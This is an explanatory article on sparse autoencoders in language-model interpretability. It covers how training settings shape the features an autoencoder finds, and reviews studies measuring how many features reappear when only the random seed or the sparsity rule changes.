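# How the training settings of interpretability tools can create findings about a neural network

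## What does a sparse autoencoder report, and what in its training can shape the report?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the network's activations for that token, and a unit that produces one of them is a neuron. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations stand for and how the network uses them. Much of their recent work relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list. Researchers have to choose the settings for the SAE's training, and these choices affect which parts it learns. An artefact is a finding that comes from those choices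 and not from the network under study.

Reading a network's neurons one at a time mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through a small case in which two concepts share a single number. The first concept adds 1 to the number when present, and the second subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as the first concept and a negative value as the second is correct unless both occur together and cancel to zero. If each concept appears independently in one input out of a hundred,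 that happens once in ten thousand inputs. The sharing works because each concept is rare, and an SAE relies on the same rarity to separate the concepts.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Call the activations for one token x, a list of n numbers. An SAE has m features, with m usually much larger than n. Each feature has a direction d<sub>i</sub>, which is also a list of n numbers, and an activation f<sub>i</sub>(x), which measures how strongly the feature is present on that input. (Some papers say "latent" for feature.) The directions together form the dictionary, and m is its width. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first calculates the feature activations:

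$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. A decoder then adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activation, to give a reconstruction of x:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights w, the offsets b and c, and the directions d so as to lower a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

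$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the part of x that the SAE misses is called the residual. The second term is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Without a limit like this, an SAE could rebuild x from a dense mixture of almost any directions, and the list would be useless as an explanation. The penalty includes the length of d<sub>i</sub> because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

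An SAE's L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so training pushes down values that ought to be large. Newer rules limit the number of active features without penalizing their size. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at k. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more features than another as long as the average is k. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it, usually with a penalty on the number of features that remain active.

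Under any of these rules, some features stop activating. A feature with zero activation contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error does not change it, and it tends to stay inactive. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Most training procedures now include a step to prevent or revive dead features.

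### A recipe, in the order in which it acts

An SAE learns its directions by training on the activations it will later describe. Google DeepMind (2025) compared Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 language models, to a microscope, but a microscope's lenses are made before anyone puts a specimen under them. The recipe is the full set of choices behind an SAE's training. Researchers first pick a layer of the network, a body of text, a width, a training length and a seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The remaining settings act in roughly the order below. The first recipe comes from the January instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), and the second from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*.

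| Setting | Anthropic | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the data | One constant for all activations, giving an average length of √n | One constant, giving a mean squared length of 1 |
| Starting directions | Random entries between −1/√n and 1/√n | Random, with length 1 |
| Starting encoder | The same numbers as the decoder, times n/m | The same numbers as the decoder |
| Starting offsets | Chosen from data so that each feature fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs | Zero |
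| Starting thresholds | 0.1 on a logarithmic scale (about 1.1) | 0.001 |
| Sparsity rule | JumpReLU with a tanh penalty | JumpReLU with a penalty for missing a target L0, and another on features that fire very often |
| Sparsity weight | Rises from zero over the whole run | Rises from zero over the first 50,000 steps |
| Optimiser | Adam, batches of 32,768 | Adam, batches of 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 by default, falling to zero over the last 20% of the run | 0.00007, after a rise over the first 1,000 steps |

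The starting offsets in Anthropic's recipe make about 10,000 features fire on each input when training begins. The sparsity weight then rises until the last step, so the number of active features falls throughout the run. Which features survive could well depend on what each had come to represent by the time the penalty was strong enough to affect it. The tanh penalty levels off as activation grows. With Anthropic's constant of 4 and directions of length 1, the penalty is 0.76 for a feature with activation 0.25 and almost exactly 1 for a feature with activation 1 or more, so the total is close to a count of active features. A further penalty, with a weight of 0.000003, applies to features that do not fire and pushes them back towards firing.

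The two recipes are both recent and from large laboratories, yet they differ on most rows, and other work adds further variations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists among the ingredients of Gemma Scope 2 a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves. In the experiments of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the sparsity weight reaches full strength after 5,000 steps, and a filter discards activations more than ten times the reference length before they are used in training.

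Nobody derived these numbers from a theory of what a network contains. The Anthropic researchers write that they "haven't extensively ablated all the decisions", meaning that they haven't tested the effect of changing each one. They also give the final sparsity weight as around 10 in one place and as 20 by default in another. By October their colleagues had replaced the random starting weights with noisy copies of data points. According to that month's instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the change lowered L0 by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4% in their largest SAE. Both are improvements in quality, but they don't show whether the old and new starting weights produce the same features.

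### Why the loss leaves the answer open

The starting weights and the training schedule can affect which features an SAE learns, because the loss is nonconvex and training can settle at points that are not the lowest. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and almost never occur together, and the SAE has two features. The ideal solution gives each concept its own feature and has zero error. Now suppose the first feature responds equally to both concepts, with direction (½, ½), and the second feature is dead. The reconstruction is then (½, ½) whichever concept is present, so the squared error is ½ on each concept and 1 in total. No small adjustment to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, lowers that total. The total would also be 1 if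 the live feature represented only the first concept, because the second would not be reconstructed at all.

Tang and colleagues prove that sticking points of this kind exist for every way of grouping concepts into shared features that an encoder can produce. They assume that concepts are very rare and leave out the offsets, and training might escape some of these points by changing the encoder and decoder together. The proof therefore does not show how often real training runs get stuck, but given these sticking points, it is unsurprising that two runs with different starts reach different solutions.

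When an SAE has more features than the activations have dimensions, many encoder-decoder pairs can reconstruct the activations perfectly, because the decoder only has to undo whatever the encoder did. Tang and colleagues show an SAE with almost no error on artificial activations built from four known directions, although none of its learned directions lines up with any of the four. Their analysis covers only the reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty favors some of these pairs over others, since an SAE whose learned directions don't match the real ones will usually need more active features per input.

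Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that there are dictionaries for which two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still switch on different features for the same input. So even if training produced the same directions every time, they would not determine which features are active for a given input. The proof does not establish how closely trained dictionaries resemble these.

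An older mathematical result, restated in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), guarantees that only one sparse combination of dictionary directions can produce a given activation if the dictionary's spark is more than twice the number of active features. The spark is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. This condition is demanding, because if just three directions lie in one plane, the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee covers, at best, inputs with a single active feature. The guarantee also assumes a known dictionary and exact reconstruction, and an SAE has neither. Shi and colleagues review theorems that guarantee recovery of the true directions, but each relies on assumptions about how the activations arise that one would have to check in a trained network.

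When the loss allows several solutions, the rest of the training recipe determines which one the SAE learns. Nelson and colleagues remark that in their experiments both the performance and the stability of SAEs were "highly dependent on the training recipe".

### What kinds of finding could a recipe create?

The simplest finding is that a feature exists. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, for security flaws in code and for lying. They warned against reading too much into the "mere existence" of features for lying, because a model can represent lies without telling any. The training settings are a separate reason for caution, because a run with different settings might have produced no such feature, or one that was active on a different set of inputs.

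A finding that a concept is absent is even less reliable. The concept may be missing from the list because the dictionary was too narrow, because its feature died, or because the sparsity rule does not suit it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK suits concepts that differ by angle and each take up the same number of dimensions. If so, changing the rule can hide some concepts and reveal others. Tang and colleagues tested several rules on artificial activations with 1,000 known directions. Their TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the directions to within a strict tolerance, while their ReLU SAE recovered none. The ReLU SAE's average best match was 0.205, where 1 is perfect and the same number of random directions would score about 0.15. This looks more like a failed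 run than a fair test of the rule, but someone who had only that run would have wrongly concluded that the activations contained no such concepts.

The number of features an SAE reports also depends on its width. Researchers choose the width, as Shi and colleagues point out, and the true number of features in the network is unknown. Excluding dead features, the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on the same layer of the same model had about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million features.

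Training settings also partly determine how often features fire. The SAEs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have 8,192 features and a TopK rule with k at 64, 128 or 256. The average feature has to fire on 0.8% of inputs when k is 64 and 3.1% when k is 256, regardless of the network. The network can affect only the spread around that average, and a penalty on frequent features, like the one in Gemma Scope 2, affects the spread too.

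Researchers also use SAEs to look for differences between two models, such as a model before and after further training. Two SAEs trained separately will learn somewhat different features even if the models are identical. Starting one SAE from a copy of the other biases the comparison toward similarity. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for their instruction-tuned models by continuing to train the ones for the original models. This makes the features easy to compare, but some of their similarity may be left over from the copy. A crosscoder learns one list of features for both models at once, which avoids having to match two lists but introduces its own training choices.

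Finally, a study may find that changing one feature changes another. Researchers combine such links into circuits, which are diagrams of how a network computes something. Any uncertainty about the two features also makes the link between them uncertain. If different training settings split the first feature in two, the link has to split or disappear, even though the network's computation hasn't changed.

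A finding of any of these kinds can also be stronger or weaker. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim about a feature. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract information about the concept from the activations. At a higher level, the learned direction is the right one. At the highest, an account built from features correctly predicts what the network will do in situations that weren't used to fit it. A lower-level claim can be true even if a higher-level one is false. For example, the activations may carry information about whether a text is in French, but the network may only appear to have one unit for French because of the width someone chose for the autoencoder.

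### What would have to stay the same?

If one of these findings is about the network, it should survive when the autoencoder is retrained on the same network with different training settings. It should also disappear, or at least look different, when the same settings are used on a changed network, such as one with scrambled weights.

The smallest change to a training recipe is a new seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses three seeds for each value of k and holds the data, their order and all other settings constant, so any difference between the resulting dictionaries comes from the seed. Nelson and colleagues base a definition on the same idea. They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. They describe identifiability as a "bare minimum" for anyone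 looking for a network's true mechanism, because if two runs give different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct.

That last step is open to argument. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If features are a convenient description, two different dictionaries could both be adequate, and there would be no single answer to how many features a network has. A wider dictionary also has room for finer distinctions, so its list should not match a narrower one entry for entry, and a mismatch between widths is weaker evidence of an artefact than a mismatch between seeds. Even a feature that returns under every seed could be shaped by the sparsity rule, since runs that share the rule also share any bias it introduces.

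## How much of the feature list changes when only the random seed changes?

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so when two runs differ only in their seed, feature 5 in one may point in the same direction as feature 9,000 in the other. Reordering the features would leave every reconstruction unchanged. Any claim that two runs agree therefore depends on the rules for pairing features and for deciding when a pair counts as the same feature.

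### Pairing features from two dictionaries

The usual rules for matching features use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest rule, maximum cosine similarity, pairs each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, so several features can share a partner. Hungarian matching gives every feature its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, but it is much slower. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, reports in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

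Suppose runs A and B have three features each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Under maximum cosine similarity, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and A3 pairs with B3. At a threshold of 0.7, all three features count as shared, and their mean similarity is 0.88. Hungarian matching uses each feature only once, so it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, which have a similarity of only 0.25. Two of the three features then count as shared, and the mean falls to 0.70.

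Suppose the features of another run, C, each match one of A's at 0.69. C's mean similarity to A is then almost the same as B's, but none of its features pass the threshold. B has close copies of two of A's features and lacks the third, while C has rotated versions of all three. The shared fraction reflects this difference and the mean does not, but the shared fraction is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.68 would take C from no shared features to three.

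A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far more similarity than chance would produce in hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) puts the average absolute cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions at about 0.035. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features whose partner changes depending on whether they are matched by encoder weights or decoder directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also gives direct evidence that such pairs behave alike. The activations of stable features and their best matches in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches.

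Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the mean instead of a threshold. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average similarity after Hungarian matching. For two dictionaries with m features each and directions a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub>, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

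where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example it is 0.70 for A and B. Dead features count as much as live ones, and the floor is above zero: at the size Song and colleagues used for their smaller language model, two sets of random directions would score roughly 0.15. The absolute value also means that a feature pointing the opposite way counts as a perfect match. In an ordinary SAE, which allows no negative activations, two such features would fire on different inputs. This may matter in practice, since Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions.

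Both the shared fraction and PW-MCC describe a pair of dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, wanted a number for each feature, so they trained many SAEs and estimated its reappearance probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos(d_i, d_j^{(k)}) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

This measure is the share of N other runs that contain at least one feature close enough to feature i. It uses maximum cosine similarity because Hungarian matching would take a lot of computation over so many runs. In a check against Hungarian matching, the two methods' sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

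The choice of rule sometimes matters more. Jedryszek and Crook trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared three seeds. In one setting, 48% of features had a maximum cosine similarity above 0.7 with a feature from another seed. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, which required Hungarian matching to choose the same partner whether it compared encoder weights or decoder directions, with a similarity above 0.7 on both.

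### Two runs, nine runs and ninety-six runs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this stricter test on language models. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

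The similarities between matched features fell into a high group and a low group, with fewer in between. Most features either reappeared nearly intact or did not reappear. This pattern is closer to run B in the example than to run C.

The headline numbers are the same in the preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), and in the conference version a year later. The EleutherAI post, however, gives 53% shared for what looks like the same experiment, with the same model, layer, width, number of tokens and threshold. In the post, the fraction of unshared features falls from 47% to 35% with a third run, whereas in the paper it reaches about 35% only after nine runs. The reason for the change is unclear, so the 42% is probably best treated as accurate to within about ten points.

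For the nine-run comparison, Paulo and Belrose matched features between all 36 pairs of SAEs and measured the share that had no match in any other run. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. If that trend continues beyond nine runs, some features would remain unmatched however many times researchers retrained the SAE.

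Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and k was 64. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Here too, most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

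Three quarters is much higher than 42%, but the studies differ in the model, the layer, the width and the strictness of the test, and neither isolates which of these is responsible. Results can differ even more on a single network. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compared three seeds of a TopK SAE trained on the third layer of Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features and k at 64. It found that 64% of features had a partner above 0.7 in both other runs. Jedryszek and Crook also compared three seeds of TopK SAEs on that layer, but used 16,384 features and values of k from 40 to 320. Without any extra penalty, fewer than 10% of their features had a partner above 0.7. Doubling the width seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so a figure for seed stability means little without the training settings that produced it.

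All these numbers could also overstate how many features recur across seeds. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and the *Neighbor Crowding* experiments all kept the data in the same order for every seed, which probably makes the runs easier to match. Retraining an SAE in the ordinary way, with freshly shuffled data, might reproduce fewer of the old features. Comparing SAEs that also share a seed would bias the result further, and Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed.

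### Training length, sparsity and width

Longer training makes runs agree more. *Neighbor Crowding* reports that 15% of features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion, excluding features that matched in only one of the other two runs. If Jedryszek and Crook trained for a short time, that could partly explain their low figure, although nobody has checked this. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, so more training seems unlikely to remove the problem.

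Runs agree less when more features can be active at once. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. In *Neighbor Crowding* the drop was far steeper, from 64% stable at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. About 69% of the features were dead at k = 256, but even among the live ones only 16% were stable. Raising k also improves the reconstruction, so anyone who picks an SAE for its low reconstruction error will tend to pick a less reproducible list.

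The evidence on width is less consistent. Wider dictionaries are often less reproducible, but this doesn't seem to be a general law. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the fraction of features with a match across seeds fell from 91.8% at a width of 512 to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although k also doubled at the last step. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% on layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

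### When theory says that two runs must agree

The spark guarantee described earlier applies to a dictionary that is already known. Song and colleagues adapt a later theorem, by Hillar and Sommer, to dictionaries that an SAE has to learn. They say that a dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different combinations of k features produce the same activation. The theorem then says that there is a particular set of

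$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse combinations with the following property. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition, and both reproduce the activations built from this set exactly, using at most k features each time, then they contain the same directions apart from order and scale. Their feature activations also agree, once one allows for the reordering and rescaling.

A TopK SAE must meet three requirements for the theorem to apply. It must use at most k features per input, which TopK guarantees. It must reconstruct the data almost perfectly, and the data must include the special set. Its encoder must also undo its decoder, so that, given an activation built from k features, the encoder returns those features at the right strengths. Song and colleagues prove that any SAE with this last property meets the spark condition.

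Real SAEs fall far short of these requirements. For the most consistent SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and k at 20, the set in the theorem has about 10<sup>133</sup> members, but they trained on only 500 million tokens. Reconstruction is also imperfect. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues captured about 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. So the theorem shows that a long feature list doesn't rule out agreement, but it gives little reason to expect agreement in a particular case. Song and colleagues concede that nobody can verify the coverage requirement from finite data, and they treat a high PW-MCC as evidence of approximate agreement, not a guarantee.

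They also tested SAEs on artificial activations with known true directions. Each activation combined three of 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with the right width and k matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the average rose to 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. In so few dimensions, random directions would match with an average similarity of roughly 0.6 by chance, so the L1 SAEs had recovered very little by the end.

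In both cases, agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true directions. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found the same connection across 16 artificial settings with 768 dimensions, where agreement between the directions learned in different runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery. This is the main argument for measuring agreement in real networks, where nobody knows the true directions.

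However, two runs can each recover nearly all the true directions and still disagree. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for 80 true directions, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77. An SAE with more features than there are true directions learns several near-copies of the same direction, and different runs keep different copies. With 80 features for 800 true directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Song and colleagues think that SAEs on language models also have more concepts to represent than features.

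On real activations, their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google. They conclude that high consistency is attainable and dispute the view that SAE features are only a convenient decomposition. The 0.82 contradicts Paulo and Belrose's 42% less than it may seem to, because it is a mean rather than a fraction above a threshold, and it comes from a different part of the network and an SAE half as wide, trained with the most consistent of six values of k. Still, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which makes this dictionary much more reproducible than the one Paulo and Belrose describe.

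### Which features fail to return

A feature that appears in only one run can look sensible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested whether the model could use the description to tell which texts activate the feature. Features shared by more runs scored higher on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 86.5% of the time. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. They picked this example to show the contrast, so it isn't typical. It shows that a feature with a clear description may not return in another run, and that another run may find concepts missing from the first list.

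Rare features return less reliably when the seed changes. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, matched features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51. The average rose with each step up in frequency and reached 0.96 for the 33 features that fired most often. Song and colleagues attribute this to concepts competing for too few features, so that most features represent common concepts and those left for rare concepts differ from run to run. They reproduced the pattern in artificial data with a similar spread of frequencies.

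Frequency is a poor predictor of whether any single feature returns, though. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* removed features with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens, then tested how well various statistics from one run predict which of the remaining features return. Given one stable and one unstable feature, choosing by frequency alone would identify the stable one about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Choosing by how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary would identify it about 82% of the time. Features in crowded regions returned more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Paulo and Belrose also found many frequent features that had no partner.

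Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features, the ones that don't return when the seed changes, matter. They deleted features from an SAE's output and measured how much worse the reconstruction became and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it used the altered reconstruction. Stable features fire about two and a half times as often as unstable ones, so the researchers compared deleting stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage. Unstable features tend to respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones respond more often to grammar or meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

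This is reassuring for anyone who wants an SAE to capture most of what a layer does, but less so for anyone searching for rare but important concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues measured damage averaged over ordinary text, and a feature that matters only in unusual situations would hardly change that average.

Unstable features also have structure, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they filled the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same region. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for those of other runs nearly as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their direction in one run also worked about as well on another.

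Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs choose different axes for the same region. For example, several concepts may lie in a plane, and each run may cover the plane with its own set of directions. To check that this could happen, they trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary directions in almost every run. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recovered. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but they do not claim that it produces all of the unstable features in GPT-2. Some of the overlap between runs would also arise by chance, because a region of 450 to 500 dimensions is more than half of the space.

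They then tried to build a more reproducible dictionary by combining the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After training on about 2 million more tokens, the new SAE captured about as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible features did worse than one that started from random weights. But during the extra training, some features of the SAE built from the most reproducible ones drifted toward directions that reappear less often. Training on reconstruction error seems to favor some unreproducible directions because they are useful for reconstruction, so an SAE that starts with reproducible features may not keep them.

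### Are L1 autoencoders more stable than TopK ones?

Findings differ on which sparsity rule gives more reproducible features. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and they cite earlier work in which L1 SAEs shared over 90% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues agree. Song and colleagues found the reverse on two models.

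| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2, layer 7 | Pythia-160M, layer 8 (Gemma 2 2B, layer 12) |
| Width | 16,384 | 16,384 (65,536) |
| Training | 1 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Measure | Share of features that return in at least 95% of runs | PW-MCC over all features |
| Settings compared | Similar numbers of active features | The most consistent setting found for each rule |
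| L1 penalty | 81% | 0.47 (0.57) |
| TopK | 52% | 0.82 (0.79) |

Width cannot explain the conflict, because it is the same for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The difference in measures is not enough to explain it either. If 81% of features have a partner above 0.7 in at least 95% of runs, the average similarity between two runs has to be at least 0.54, even if every other feature scores zero, but Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that the order of the rules stayed the same. For TopK the two studies are fairly close, since a PW-MCC of 0.82 fits well with an average reappearance probability of 0.75. The disagreement is mostly about the L1 SAEs, which must have differed between the two studies.

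Dead and rare features are the most likely difference. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had many features that fired rarely or never and had almost no similarity across runs, which they say pulled the average down. If the live features matched at 0.9, about half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. Their plots of similarity against frequency support this explanation, but they did not recalculate the score without the dead features or retrain the SAEs with fewer of them. Gerasimov and colleagues' training setup includes an auxiliary loss that keeps features alive. If they also used it for their L1 SAEs, that could be why those SAEs did so well, but this is an inference.

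Tuning may also have contributed. On Pythia-160M, the most consistent L1 setting was the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, so a better one may lie outside the range they searched. The most consistent TopK setting was the smallest k, and a small k favors agreement. L1 SAEs might also need longer training, since agreement was still rising for some of the rules when training stopped. None of these studies tests either explanation.

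Experiments on artificial data show that the ranking of TopK and L1 can depend on what the SAE is trained on. TopK recovered the true directions far better than L1 in Song and colleagues' 8-dimensional test and in Tang and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 known directions. Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions per input, and found that L1 did better when there were more true directions. Both rules reached an average similarity of 0.98 with 3,072 true directions, but L1 scored 0.97 and TopK 0.81 with 6,144, and L1 scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23 with 9,216. Nobody knows which of these artificial settings most resembles the activations of a language model.

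Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK might be less stable because a tiny change in the input can push one feature out of the top k and bring another in. This discontinuity may give training more places to get stuck. They did not test the idea, and one result suggests that it is not the full explanation. JumpReLU also has a sudden cutoff, but Gerasimov and colleagues found 3% of its features unstable, compared with 10% for TopK at a similar number of active features.

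L1 SAEs may also be more stable partly because they reconstruct less accurately. With about 62 active features, Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 SAEs captured 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64. The stability gap is smaller between SAEs with similar reconstruction, but it remains. L1 SAEs with 91 active features and TopK SAEs with 32 both captured 86% of the variance, and 76% of the L1 features were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features. Poorer reconstruction therefore does not fully explain L1's advantage on GPT-2, although L1 needed almost three times as many active features to match TopK's reconstruction. Whether L1 would also be more stable on Pythia-160M probably depends on how many of its features are still alive at the end of training.

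## What do resampling and auxiliary losses add to the feature list?

The number of features still alive at the end of training depends partly on how training handles dead ones. Reviving every dead feature in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained would have almost tripled its number of live features. Researchers usually treat resampling and auxiliary losses as ways to stop an SAE from wasting capacity. But these methods also determine where a revived feature starts and which inputs it learns from first, which could affect what it ends up representing.

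### How a feature dies

With the L1 loss given earlier, a small increase in a feature's activation changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = -2\,(x-\hat{x})\cdot d_i + \lambda\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the benefit of explaining more of the residual, and the second is the added penalty. If the direction has length 1, training raises the activation only when the residual's component along that direction exceeds λ/2. The directions start out random, and in 768 dimensions a random direction typically captures less than 4% of the residual's length. A strong penalty can therefore push a feature's activation to zero on every input before its direction has become useful. In February 2024 Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty for "killing off features before they find a useful direction", and used this to explain a large group of features in its earlier SAEs that almost never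 activated.

As noted earlier, a silent feature tends to stay silent. The gradients for its direction and its encoder weights show why:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = f_i\left(-2\,(x-\hat{x}) + \lambda\,\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{w_i\cdot x+b_i>0\}\,x$$

When a feature is inactive on every input, its decoder weights get no gradient because f<sub>i</sub> is zero. Its encoder weights get none because ReLU is flat below zero, even if the feature could explain a large residual well. The feature can become active again only by accident, for example if the encoder subtracts a learned offset from its inputs and that offset changes.

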